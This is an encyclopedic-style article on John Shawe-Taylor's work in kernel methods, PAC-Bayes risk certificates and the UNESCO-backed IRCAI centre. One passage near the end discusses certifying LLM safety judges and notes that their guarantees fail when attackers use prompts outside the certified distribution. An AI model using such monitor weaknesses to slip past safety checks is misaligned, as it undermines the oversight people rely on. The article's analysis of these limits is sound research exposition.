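# John Shawe-Taylor: learning theory, IRCAI and international AI governance

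## From kernel methods to a UNESCO Chair

John Shawe-Taylor is a British computer scientist and a professor at University College London (UCL). He works on statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how programs learn from examples and how reliable the results are. In the 1990s and 2000s he helped develop kernel methods, for a time one of the leading approaches to machine learning, and wrote two textbooks on them with Nello Cristianini. He has held the UNESCO Chair in Artificial Intelligence at UCL since 2018. He also directs the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) in Ljubljana, Slovenia.

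UNESCO is the United Nations body for education, science and culture. A UNESCO Chair is a university post and programme that UNESCO recognises. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Chair on Artificial Intelligence at University College London*, British holders do more than their own research. They also advise the Commission and the government on policy and review applications to UNESCO. IRCAI is a Category 2 centre, an institute under UNESCO's auspices that a member state sets up and funds and that is not legally part of UNESCO. The Chair helped to establish it at the Jožef Stefan Institute, a research institute in Ljubljana, and it was the first Category 2 institute to deal directly with AI. Both the Chair and the centre work towards the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN member states adopted in 2015 to meet by 2030.

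In a 2019 interview with the AI news site Synced, *Humans Don't Realize How Biased They Are Until AI Reproduces the Same Bias*, Shawe-Taylor gave a reason for a learning theorist to do this work. Large companies, he said, can solve a problem by spending heavily on data and computation and trying every variant of a system until one works. People in developing countries cannot afford to do that, so they need methods that researchers understand well enough to get right without hundreds of trial runs. He regards finding such methods as a theoretical problem. His career suggests a more practical reason too, because he had coordinated European research networks and had worked with colleagues in Ljubljana about ten years before IRCAI opened.

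### From graphs to learning machines

His first subject was graph theory, the mathematics of points and the lines that join them. In a distance-regular graph, the same set of counts describes how the other points lie around every point. In his doctoral thesis at Royal Holloway, University of London, Shawe-Taylor let each point have its own set of counts. This adds only one new family of graphs, in which the points fall into two groups, with lines running only between the groups and one set of counts for each group. Godsil and Shawe-Taylor published this result in *Distance-regularised graphs are distance-regular or distance-biregular* and extended much of the older theory to the larger class.

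Sources differ on the year of Shawe-Taylor's doctorate. Royal Holloway's repository dates his thesis, *Regularity and transitivity in graphs*, to 1986, while the University of Southampton's dates it to 1985. Orbicom, a network of UNESCO Chairs, also gives 1986 in the career summary on its page *Shawe-Taylor, John*, which it took from his old UCL page.

He then took a master's degree in the foundations of information technology at Imperial College and turned to neural networks. These are programs built from layers of simple units, with connections whose strengths, or weights, are adjusted by training. His early papers applied ideas from graph theory to feedforward networks, in which signals run only from input to output. If certain rearrangements of the input should leave the answer unchanged, one can design a network whose wiring diagram has the same symmetries and give equal weights to all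 connections that a symmetry maps onto one another. Such a network respects the symmetry without having to learn it from data, and it has fewer weights to fit.

According to Orbicom, Shawe-Taylor became professor of computing science in 1996 and moved to the University of Southampton in 2003 to lead its ISIS research group. In July 2006 he became director of UCL's Centre for Computational Statistics and Machine Learning. He headed UCL's computer science department from 2010 to 2019.

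### Kernels and the support vector machine

A program's training data are the examples it learns from, such as a few thousand emails, each labelled "spam" or "not spam". Generalisation is how well the trained program performs on new examples from the same source. A program that merely memorised its training emails would label all of them correctly but might do no better than chance on new ones.

The simplest classifiers are linear. They treat each example as a point and separate the two classes with a straight line, or with a flat plane when there are more than two coordinates. Linear methods are fast and well understood, but many patterns are not linear. If one class lies inside a circle around the origin and the other lies outside it, no straight line can separate them. But we can give each point (x₁, x₂) three new coordinates, x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂². In these coordinates, the circle's equation,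 x₁² + x₂² = r², describes a flat plane, which a linear method can find.

The difficulty is that useful spaces of this kind, called feature spaces, may have millions of coordinates. A kernel gets round this. It is a function that measures the similarity of two items as an inner product in a feature space that need not be computed. (The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.) In the example above, the inner product of two mapped points x and z equals (x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)², which takes only the two original coordinates of each. If φ stands for the mapping into the feature space, then

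K(x, z) = ⟨φ(x), φ(z)⟩.

Any algorithm that uses its data only through inner products can replace them with a kernel, which lets it find nonlinear patterns with little extra computation. The popular Gaussian kernel corresponds to a feature space with infinitely many dimensions. The algorithm's only information about the examples themselves is the kernel matrix, a table of the similarity between every pair.

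The best-known algorithm of this type is the support vector machine (SVM), which Boser, Guyon and Vapnik introduced at a learning theory conference in 1992, as Cristianini (2001) recounts in *Support Vector and Kernel Machines*. An SVM separates two classes with the widest possible margin, the margin being the distance from the separating plane to the nearest training example. Its prediction for a new item x is the sign of

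Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b,

where the xᵢ are the training examples, yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to class, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. Most of the αᵢ usually come out as zero. The examples that keep a weight are the support vectors, and they alone decide the prediction.

The wide margin helps prevent overfitting, which happens when a flexible method fits accidents in its training data. With enough coordinates, a plane can separate almost any set of points, including points with random labels. But the statistical guarantee for a wide-margin plane does not depend on the number of coordinates. Shawe-Taylor was among those who worked out error bounds of this kind.

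### A worked example: "cat" and "car"

Kernels do not require numerical data. *Text Classification using String Kernels* (Lodhi, Saunders and colleagues, 2002) defined one for raw text. All five researchers, including Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini, listed Royal Holloway's computer science department as their address. Their kernel compares two texts by the sequences of k letters they share. The letters must appear in the right order but may have gaps between them. A sequence that spans n characters of the text has weight λⁿ, where λ is a decay factor between 0 and 1, so gaps reduce the weight. The sequence c-a-r has weight λ³ in "card" but only λ⁶ in "custard".

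With k = 2, the words "cat" and "car" have these coordinates:

| | c-a | c-t | a-t | c-r | a-r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | λ² | λ³ | λ² | 0 | 0 |
| car | λ² | 0 | 0 | λ³ | λ² |

They share only c-a, so the inner product is λ² · λ² = λ⁴. To stop long texts from scoring high merely because they are long, one divides by the square root of the product of each text's similarity to itself. That self-similarity is 2λ⁴ + λ⁶ for both words, and the result is

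λ⁴ / (2λ⁴ + λ⁶) = 1 / (2 + λ²).

At λ = 0.5 this is 0.44. "Cat" and "bat", which share a-t, also score 0.44, and "car" and "bat" score zero. With a method that counts whole words, all three pairs would score zero.

Real texts need longer sequences, for which the saving is large. For k = 5 and an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, the feature space has more than 14 million coordinates. Lodhi and colleagues avoid writing them out by building up the kernel value one character at a time from its values on shorter pieces of the two texts. This takes time proportional to k times the product of the text lengths.

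They tested the kernel with an SVM that sorted Reuters news stories by topic. On modest subsets it could do better than the standard word-count method, although it used no information about words, grammar or the language. On the full collection of 9,603 training and 3,299 test stories, the exact calculation was too slow, so they approximated it with a small selection of letter sequences. The approximation was close, but the need for it pointed to a weakness of kernel methods in general.

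### The two textbooks

Cristianini and Shawe-Taylor published their first book, *An Introduction to Support Vector Machines*, in 2000. It brought together for students the learning theory, optimisation and kernels that were then scattered across conference papers from different fields. In his 2001 tutorial, Cristianini listed the textbook, an annual workshop and a central website among the signs that a community had formed.

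Their second book, *Kernel Methods for Pattern Analysis*, followed in 2004 and presented kernels and algorithms as parts that could be combined. One chooses a kernel to suit the data, such as strings, graphs or images, and an algorithm to suit the task, such as classifying, clustering or finding correlations. A specialist in proteins could thus design a kernel and use it with any existing algorithm. Synced describes both books as having become standard works. Later researchers cited the second as a reference for the field as a whole. *Two-Stage Learning Kernel Algorithms*, a 2010 paper, cites it for the success of kernel algorithms across many applications.

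### Alignment, correlation, outliers and boosting

The kit leaves open which kernel to pick. Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, offered a test in 2001 that needs no training run. What goes in is the kernel matrix K for m training examples and the list y of their labels, +1 or −1. A perfect kernel would give +1 to every pair from the same class and −1 to every other pair, and these values form the matrix yy′. Out comes the alignment,

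A = ⟨K, yy′⟩ / (m √⟨K, K⟩),

where the brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries. This is the cosine of the angle between the actual and the perfect matrix. They proved that the alignment of a random sample is very likely to be close to its expected value, so that a good score on the training data should carry over to new data.

Their experiments partly supported this. On a breast cancer dataset, adjusting a linear kernel to the labels raised its alignment on test data from 0.092 to 0.219 when 80% of the examples were used for training. With only 20%, it fell from 0.081 to 0.034. The error of an SVM improved very slightly, and results on a second dataset were less conclusive. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) kept the idea but changed the definition of alignment, and reported consistent gains over adding the candidate kernels together with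 equal weights.

Kernel canonical correlation analysis finds correlations in paired data, such as pictures and their captions. It takes one kernel matrix for each side of the pairs and returns the directions in the two feature spaces along which the sides correlate most strongly, so that pictures and texts can be compared in a common space. Shawe-Taylor first applied it to language, using English documents and their French translations, in *Inferring a Semantic Representation of Text via Cross-Language Correlation Analysis*, written with Vinokourov and Cristianini. In *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2004), Hardoon, Szedmak and Shawe-Taylor credited other groups with preliminary versions of the method from 2001 and applied it to 1,200 web images with text about sport, aviation and paintball. They used half of the pairs for training. When given the text from each of the other 600 pairs, the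 method ranked the exact matching image in its top ten 59.5% of the time, compared with 8% for an older technique.

In the same paper, Hardoon and colleagues warned that in a rich enough feature space perfect correlations always exist, even between pictures and unrelated captions. They therefore penalised large weights, choosing the penalty at which results on real and shuffled pairs differed most. Without the penalty, success at finding images of the right class fell from about 92% to 44% in one comparison. Shawe-Taylor returned to the problem in 2017 as one of six co-authors of *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods*, a survey by Uurtio, Monteiro and colleagues that covers ways to test whether a correlation is significant and will generalise.

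The one-class SVM needs no labels. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) describe a method that takes a set of examples and a chosen fraction ν, such as 5%, and finds a function that is positive on a simple region and negative elsewhere. A new example from the same source should fall outside the region with probability at most ν. They showed that, as in an ordinary SVM, this function is a sum of kernels over what may be a small part of the training data. The obvious use is to detect faults or intrusions, where normal examples are plentiful and abnormal ones rare. The journal version, by Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, has the same title and is among Shawe-Taylor's most cited papers, with 5,183 citations in one university's count.

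LPBoost belongs to a related family of methods called boosting, which combines many weak classifiers, each only somewhat better than guessing, into a weighted vote. In *Linear Programming Boosting via Column Generation*, Demiriz, Bennett and Shawe-Taylor (2002) start with labelled examples and a procedure that produces weak classifiers, and find the voting weights by linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints. Because there are too many possible weak classifiers to list, their algorithm solves the problem for a few, uses the solution to identify which examples are still hard, uses the procedure to find a classifier that does well on those, and repeats until no new classifier would help. The final vote used few classifiers, and the method was competitive with AdaBoost, the usual boosting algorithm, in accuracy and the amount of computation needed. *IPBoost*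 (2020) builds on the same scheme but replaces the linear program with an integer program to reduce the harm done by wrong labels in the training data.

### What replaced kernels

During the 2010s, deep neural networks, which have many layers, took over most applications, including images, speech and text. Two differences explain much of this shift. Kernel methods use features fixed in advance, while a deep network learns its features from the data; alignment was an early attempt to narrow that gap. The kernel matrix also grows with the square of the number of examples, so a million examples produce a trillion entries, whereas a network can train on small batches, one after another.

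Shawe-Taylor told Synced in 2019 that he had started with neural networks but moved away from them because nobody could train or understand them well enough to use them reliably. The two textbooks came out during what he called the "winter of deep learning". In his view, kernel methods, with their clear statistical framework, "set the scene for the reemergence of deep learning" because researchers could return to richer models with better tools for analysing them.

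This is a participant's view, and it is more convincing about theory than about engineering. Neural networks succeeded in the 2010s largely because of bigger datasets, graphics processors and backpropagation, a training method that was in use before the SVM. He also argued that theory had fallen behind again and that researchers needed to find out when and why deep networks work and when they fail, which is harder to dispute. He thought the rivalry between the two camps had been good for the science.

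### European networks and the road to Ljubljana

Much of the kernel work took place inside European projects, which gave Shawe-Taylor his first experience of running international research. He coordinated the NeuroCOLT projects on neural and computational learning. A NeuroCOLT technical report from 2000, by Cristianini, Huma Lodhi and Shawe-Taylor, introduced a kernel for the meaning of words. He was then scientific coordinator of PASCAL (Pattern Analysis, Statistical Modelling and Computational Learning), a "network of excellence" under the EU's Sixth Framework Programme for research, which had 57 partners according to Orbicom. The UK National Commission for UNESCO credits his coordination with influencing a generation of researchers and spreading machine learning in science and industry. That credit is generous and the influence is hard to measure, but the network did give him contacts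 and administrative experience that few theorists have.

His link with Slovenia is also older than his UNESCO posts. He had studied at the University of Ljubljana, and the AI laboratory of the Jožef Stefan Institute lists him as a researcher and project manager on its page *John Shawe-Taylor*. In 2010 he and Jan Rupnik, of the same institute, wrote *Multi-View Canonical Correlation Analysis*, which extended correlation analysis from two kinds of data to any number, with computation that grows only in proportion to the number of examples. He was already a colleague at the institute when Slovenia chose it to host a UNESCO centre for AI.

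The UK National Commission for UNESCO describes the Chair as a team of researchers across UCL led by Shawe-Taylor, and by 2023 Orbicom listed Maria Perez-Ortiz as chairholder alongside him. He told Synced that the role was "quite open-ended" and that its main benefit was access to UNESCO's support. He chose to focus first on education. He hoped that AI could find the right teaching material for each learner, and he was already working on this in X5gon, a European project that searches open educational videos and documents.

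## Guarantees about performance on unseen data

Alongside his work on kernels, Shawe-Taylor has tried since the 1990s to prove how well a trained predictor will do on new data. The results are bounds, or upper limits, on the predictor's true error, which is its expected error rate on new examples from the same source as the training data. The training error, the share of training examples the predictor gets wrong, is easy to measure but tends to be lower than the true error.

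### Why worst-case bounds are too loose

Suppose that someone fixes a single predictor before seeing any data. Its error on n random examples is then a fair estimate of its true error, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ error on the examples + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

In his lecture slides *Statistical Learning Theory for Modern Machine Learning*, Shawe-Taylor (2023) describes δ as "the probability of being misled by the training set". With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term adds only 0.5 percentage points. Theorists call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

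A learning algorithm, however, chooses its predictor after seeing the data, and among many candidates some will look good by luck. The worst-case remedy is to require the inequality to hold for every predictor the algorithm could have chosen. If there are |H| of them, ln(|H|/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. With 60,000 examples, the last term is then about 13.6, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is below roughly 1,360%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, since no error rate exceeds 100%.

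A more refined measure, the VC dimension, also works for infinitely many predictors. It is the largest number of points that the predictors can label in every possible way. Bounds based on it are still pessimistic. *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning* attributes this partly to the assumption that the learner faces the hardest possible target and input distribution, whereas real problems are usually easier.

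### Luckiness

Vladimir Vapnik's structural risk minimisation (1982) was an early way to make worst-case bounds less pessimistic. It arranges predictors in classes from simple to complex before the data are seen, so that the complexity term in each predictor's bound depends only on its own class. Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998), in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, let the arrangement depend on the data.

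Their tool is a luckiness function, which ranks predictors by a favourable property they have on the training sample. The proof compares this sample with an imaginary second one of the same size. If luckiness on the first sample reliably limits how many ways equally lucky predictors can label both samples together, the bound has to count only those labellings. The bound is tight on favourable data, where there are few of them, and loose but still true on unfavourable data.

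The margin of a support vector machine is the best-known example. For planes in a space with d coordinates, the VC dimension is d + 1. But if all examples lie within a distance R of the origin and the plane separates the classes with margin γ, the quantity R²/γ² can replace d. With R = 1, this quantity is 100 when γ = 0.1 and 10,000 when γ = 0.01.

Margin bounds of this kind seldom gave a usable number. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (Langford and Shawe-Taylor, 2002) reduced the constant from about 1,000 in the earlier bound to 9 or 18, and removed a factor that grew with the square of the logarithm of the sample size. The improvement came from PAC-Bayes theory, which had developed from the luckiness framework.

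### From luckiness to PAC-Bayes

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a distribution over predictors that is fixed before any data arrive. David MacKay had suggested that a model's "evidence", the probability it assigns to the observed data, is linked to how well it generalises. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson made the first formal link in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (1997), according to Shawe-Taylor's slides *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*. Their bound improves with the size of the largest ball that fits inside the set of weight settings that classify every training example correctly. A large ball means that the weights need not be precise. The proof used the luckiness framework, and the bound still depended on the number of dimensions.

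A year later, McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved guarantees for any prior on any set of predictors. Two of the paper's seven references are to papers by Shawe-Taylor and his co-authors. McAllester wanted the prior to be able to express real knowledge about the problem, without the guarantee depending on that knowledge being right. A badly chosen prior loosens the bound but does not make it false. Alquier (2021) counts the bounds in the 1997 and 1998 papers as the original PAC-Bayes bounds. That seems a fair way to share credit for the idea, although the general theorems are McAllester's.

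### The PAC-Bayes-kl bound

John Langford and Matthias Seeger found a sharper version in 2001, and Andreas Maurer improved its dependence on the sample size in 2004. With probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of training examples, which come independently from one source.
- P is the prior, a distribution over predictors that does not depend on these n examples.
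- Q is the distribution over predictors that training produces. PAC-Bayes theorists call it the posterior, but it need not follow from P by Bayes' rule.
- The two errors are averages over Q. To classify an item, one draws a predictor at random from Q, with a fresh draw for each item.
- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) over predictors drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on predictors to which P gave little weight.
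- kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the same divergence for two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p.
- δ is the probability that the sample was misleading and the bound fails.

The inequality holds for every Q at once, so one can choose Q after seeing the data, and even search for the Q with the lowest bound. The bound depends on how far training has moved Q from the prior, and no longer directly on the size of the network.

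In an invented example with n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and a training error of 1%, ln(2√n/δ) is about 9.2. If KL(Q‖P) = 3,000, the right-hand side is 3,009.2 / 60,000, or 0.0502. The risk certificate is the largest true error p for which kl(0.01‖p) is at most 0.0502, which is about 7.8%. If KL(Q‖P) = 300, the right-hand side falls to 0.0052 and the certificate to about 2.4%. Even if Q equalled P, the certificate would be about 1.2%.

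An older form of the bound adds the square root of half the right-hand side to the training error. It gives 16.8% and 6.1% for the first two cases, which shows how much tighter the kl form is when errors are small.

### PAC-Bayes with Backprop

Langford and Rich Caruana computed such bounds for neural networks in 2001. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous ones for networks with many more weights than training examples. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, then brought the certificates much closer to the measured errors. Shawe-Taylor and Csaba Szepesvári were the other two authors. Their method, PAC-Bayes with Backprop, has four steps:

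1. Choose a prior. Each weight gets a bell curve with a centre and a spread. The centres are either random starting values or the weights of a network trained in the usual way on part of the data. In the latter case only the remaining data can serve for the certificate, because the prior must not depend on the examples in the bound.
2. Train Q on the bound. Q starts out equal to the prior. At each step the program draws a set of weights from Q, computes the bound and adjusts the centres and spreads by backpropagation to lower it. A count of errors gives no slope to follow, so a smooth substitute, cross-entropy, stands in for it, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This step uses all the training data.
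3. Estimate the training error by sampling. Nobody can average over infinitely many networks, so the researchers drew 150,000 from Q and added an allowance for chance, which fails with probability at most 0.01.
4. Invert the bound. With δ = 0.025, a numerical search finds the largest true error that is compatible with the estimate. Together with the sampling step, this certificate holds with probability at least 96.5%.

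The researchers used two standard image collections: MNIST, with 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each has another 10,000 images for testing. The results below, in per cent, are for one of their new training objectives. The last column gives the test error of the same type of network after ordinary training.

| Data and network | Data used for the prior | Certificate | Test error | Ordinary training |
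|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | none | 31.55 | 9.21 | 1.52 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 2.79 | 2.02 | 1.52 |
| MNIST, convolutional | none | 21.65 | 5.13 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 1.55 | 1.04 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 21.74 | 16.68 | 14.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 18.06 | 14.63 | 14.13 |

For the fully connected MNIST network, the best certificate that Dziugaite and Roy had reported in 2018 was 21%, for a predictor with a test error of 12%. The new certificate was 2.79%, with a test error of 2.02%. The 15-layer network has about 13 million weights, too many for a worst-case count to give a useful guarantee.

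Most of the tightness comes from the learned prior. In the convolutional MNIST network, the centre of the prior already had a test error of 1.04%, and training on the bound did not improve it. The certificate therefore provides much the same information as an ordinary test on the 30,000 images not used to learn the prior. If the prior had the same error rate on those images, an ordinary test would give an upper limit of about 1.2%, which is lower than the certificate. With a random prior, nearly all the learning comes from training on the bound, but the certificates are far above the test errors.

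There is also a trade-off between accuracy and the strength of the guarantee. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues gave the KL term much less weight in training, the test error of the convolutional network with a random prior fell from 5.13% to 3.05%, but its certificate rose from 21.65% to 28.24%.

Researchers can also use the certificate to choose training settings such as the learning rate, which normally requires a separate validation set. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST data, settings with lower certificates also tended to have lower test errors. Picking the best of many certificates requires a correction, but even 42 million combinations of settings would add less than 0.001 to the right-hand side of the bound.

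### Certificates against test sets

This work aims at self-certified learning, which uses all the available data both to train a predictor and to certify its error. In 2020 the researchers called their method a promising example and said that a firm claim would need tests on many more datasets and architectures. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues asked whether self-certified learning is better than holding back a test set. A test set also gives a rigorous bound, because the predictor does not depend on it.

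Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used four public datasets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples and randomly deleted up to 98% of each. For the conventional approach, they trained an ordinary network on 90% of the remaining data and computed two standard test-set bounds from the other 10%. The self-certified network used all the remaining data. Its certificates were competitive with the test-set bounds on the larger samples and clearly tighter when at least 75% of the data was gone. In the most extreme cases, on the two smallest datasets, the test-set bounds were between 70% and 80%, while the certificates were below 20% on one dataset and below 50% on the other. The researchers concluded that they had achieved self-certified learning for small datasets.

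The set-up partly explains the size of that gap. The smallest samples had 75 and 92 examples, so the conventional approach had only eight or nine left for testing. The researchers acknowledged that the split matters, though they had seen similar results with 20% held out. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, also in 2021, found that PAC-Bayes bounds could at best match test-set bounds on small samples. They used artificial data with one-dimensional inputs and a different way of finding predictors, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. The practical case for certificates is therefore strongest where labelled examples are scarce. With plenty of data, a test set is simpler and requires much less computation, because the probabilistic network has twice as many parameters, takes longer to train and needs the sampling step.

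### Certificates for language models

These experiments were small by current standards. Language models have billions of weights, and researchers have made certificates work for them by reducing what counts towards the bound. If one adapts an existing model, the original weights can belong to the prior. Only the change then adds to the KL term, by an amount that depends on the number of bits needed to write it down. A change that takes b bits receives a prior probability of roughly 2 to the power of −b, so its KL term is about 0.69b. This is the old idea of structural risk minimisation, with simplicity measured by description length.

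Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to a model with 4 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The researchers used it to train a strong "teacher", trained a "student" with very few adjustable numbers to imitate the teacher, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, they treated the random numbers as a separate input, so that the prompt, the random numbers and the weights fully determine the answer.

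The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy and was on average 14,796 times more compressible. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the original model and within 6–11% of what the student achieved. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for this kind of training at this scale.

The closest successor to self-certified learning is Lamb, Torr and Rudner's *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. They adapted five such judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets of 792 to 300,567 examples, and used the same data for training and certification. LoRA, the standard method of adding a small set of trainable weights, gave vacuous bounds every time. Their most compact variant gave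 the tightest certificate in all 40 comparisons.

For one judge with 8 billion parameters, they cut the description from 576 bits to 80 in the smallest variant by storing one scaling factor instead of 32. Including the overhead of the code, 80 bits give a KL term of about 63. With a hypothetical training error of 10%, that would certify an error of at most about 27% with 792 examples and under 11% with 300,567. On the largest dataset, their actual certificates for this variant were between 16.9% and 22.6%, but its test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

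A guarantee can also apply to a model's prompt, with the weights left unchanged. There are so many possible prompts that a uniform prior gives vacuous bounds on small samples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses more informative priors.

These guarantees require the original model to be independent of the certification data. Public benchmarks may not meet this condition, because they may have been in the model's training data. Zhu and colleagues also point out that many models in use are far larger than theirs, and that nobody has shown that equally small changes are enough for those models.

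### What a certificate covers

The most important condition is that new data come from the same source as the old. A certificate for a spam filter is no longer valid when spammers change their methods. Lamb and colleagues state that a judge needs a new certificate if the model it monitors, that model's instructions or the mix of prompts changes. This is a serious restriction for a safety tool, since attackers look for prompts it has not encountered. The certification sample can include adversarial prompts, but the guarantee then extends only to more prompts of the same kind. Zhu and colleagues can cover a new source if they have labelled examples from it. The compression penalty then disappears, leaving what is in effect an ordinary test-set bound.

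The error in a certificate is also measured against the labels in the data, even if those labels are biased. If a bank's past decisions were biased and a program learns to reproduce them, it will have a low error by that standard and a good certificate. The error can also be low on average but high for some people. A limit of 2.4% is compatible with a program that is always wrong about a group making up 2% of the examples. The mathematics doesn't cover misuse either, so a certificate for a face recognition system is equally valid whoever operates the system and for whatever purpose.

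Researchers have partly addressed two other restrictions. The basic theorem bounds one measure of error, with values between 0 and 1, although a missed tumour and a false alarm are very different mistakes. Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj addressed this in *Controlling multiple errors simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes bound* (2024), which *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) cites. Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier score, which penalises a judge for stating probabilities that turn out wrong, so their guarantee also covers how far the judge's stated confidence can be trusted.

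The other restriction is that the certificates of 2020 cover a randomised predictor. Most users want a fixed network that gives the same answer each time, and the certificates do not apply to the network at the centre of Q, even where it is more accurate. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that Biggs and Guedj found useful bounds in 2022 for fixed networks of a special type with one hidden layer. The same paper objects that bounds for compressed language models hold for the compressed version and not necessarily for the original. Lamb and colleagues avoid the problem by putting all of Q's weight on one compressed judge, so the certificate applies to that judge, provided it is the version used.

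In 2021 Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggested that certificates could help set performance standards for governing algorithms. A regulator using them would still have to confirm by other means that the certification data are correctly labelled and represent the people and situations the system will be applied to.

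## How IRCAI and its development projects work

IRCAI grew out of Slovenia's work on open educational resources, teaching materials that anyone may use and adapt for free. The country hosted a world congress on them in September 2017, and in May 2018 its education ministry adopted a proposal for an AI centre under UNESCO's auspices. Slovenia described the plan to other EU governments in a note, *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence under the auspices of UNESCO* (Council of the European Union, 2019). Under the plan, the Jožef Stefan Institute's Centre for Knowledge Transfer in Information Technologies would become the new centre. The unit's head, Mitja Jermol, is now IRCAI's deputy director. The unit had helped to build VideoLectures.net, an online library of recorded lectures, which may explain why so much of IRCAI's work consists of education, networks and events.

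### From proposal to launch

UNESCO's leadership welcomed the idea in November 2018 and asked for a detailed plan. UNESCO sent a technical mission in January 2019 to assess the centre's feasibility, and its Executive Board recommended approval that spring (UNESCO, 2019). The General Conference, the assembly of all member states, approved the centre that November with the support of all 193 countries, according to *Signing of the agreement to establish an International AI Research Centre* (2020) on GOV.SI, the Slovenian government's website. GOV.SI dates the decision to 26 November, but the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Ljubljana seat of UNESCO-sponsored global AI research centre* dates it to 25 November.

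Slovenia and UNESCO signed their agreement on 5 March 2020. According to GOV.SI's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence in full swing*, the centre was fully operational a month later and was working on an AI policy observatory for the OECD and a service that tracked the spread of the coronavirus. The agreement came into force on 1 October 2020, after Slovenia's parliament ratified it.

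IRCAI then held its public launch online on 29 and 30 March 2021. GOV.SI's *The launch event of IRCAI* (2021) reports that Shawe-Taylor, speaking as director, described the centre's first results and the steps that had led to its creation, and invited people to join the projects on its website.

### Money, control and the UNESCO name

Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list, printed the full English text of the agreement in the ratifying law, *Zakon o ratifikaciji Sporazuma med Vlado Republike Slovenije in Organizacijo Združenih narodov* (2020). The agreement makes the Slovenian government responsible for "all the resources, either financial or in kind" that the centre needs to function, including premises and administrative staff. The money passes through the Jožef Stefan Institute. UNESCO promises no funding, but it may lend experts or exchange staff within the limits of its budget.

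Slovenia pays only part of IRCAI's costs. IRCAI (2020) described itself as "partially directly funded" by the state, and *Artificial intelligence research centre kicking into action* in The Slovenia Times reported that the centre would also have to raise other money. Both accounts would be consistent with the state paying for the centre's core costs and IRCAI raising money for projects. The largest grant announced in IRCAI's *News* is €9 million from the EU for RAIDO, a research project on trustworthy and "green" AI. IRCAI coordinates the project, so part of that sum presumably goes to partners.

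A governing board approves the centre's programmes, annual work plan and staffing, and examines the auditors' reports. Slovenian bodies hold five of at most nine seats. The Slovenian government, the National Commission for UNESCO and the Jožef Stefan Institute have one each, and universities based in Slovenia have two. UNESCO's Director-General has one seat, and up to three other member states can join.

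The director reports to this board every year, and every second year the report includes a self-assessment of the centre's contribution to UNESCO's programme. Shawe-Taylor is still director in late 2026. IRCAI (2026) identified him as director in its account of its sixth anniversary in May, and the current version of IRCAI's *Team* page lists him first among 23 people, as head, with Jermol as deputy and Davor Orlić as chief operations officer. Not every IRCAI programme is Shawe-Taylor's personal work. At the anniversary he introduced the mission and strategy, while colleagues presented the individual programmes, and Orlić co-wrote the announcement of the Global Top 100, IRCAI's list of AI projects.

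In 2020 Jermol expected the centre to operate independently of the institute within about two years. The centre still has its offices at the institute, and nearly all its staff use the institute's email addresses.

IRCAI is officially connected to UNESCO and may add "under the auspices of UNESCO" to its title and use the UNESCO logo on its documents, subject to UNESCO's rules. UNESCO is not legally responsible for what the centre does. IRCAI's awards are therefore its own judgement, although people who see UNESCO's name beside them could easily think otherwise.

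The agreement ran for six years, and either side could end it with 30 days' notice. Renewal required an evaluation by UNESCO, which Slovenia or the centre had to pay for. At the anniversary, the institute's director, Leon Cizelj, welcomed an extension of IRCAI's UNESCO status for another eight years.

### His case for AI in development

Shawe-Taylor told Synced in 2019 that poorer countries cannot afford to solve problems with brute-force computation. He also said that existing datasets were Western and reflected a "Western way of seeing and doing things", which made systems trained on them less useful elsewhere. Data from other cultures and environments would help, because a system should learn from examples that resemble its task. A reading tutor trained on American schoolbooks, for instance, may do badly in a Nigerian classroom however good its algorithm is.

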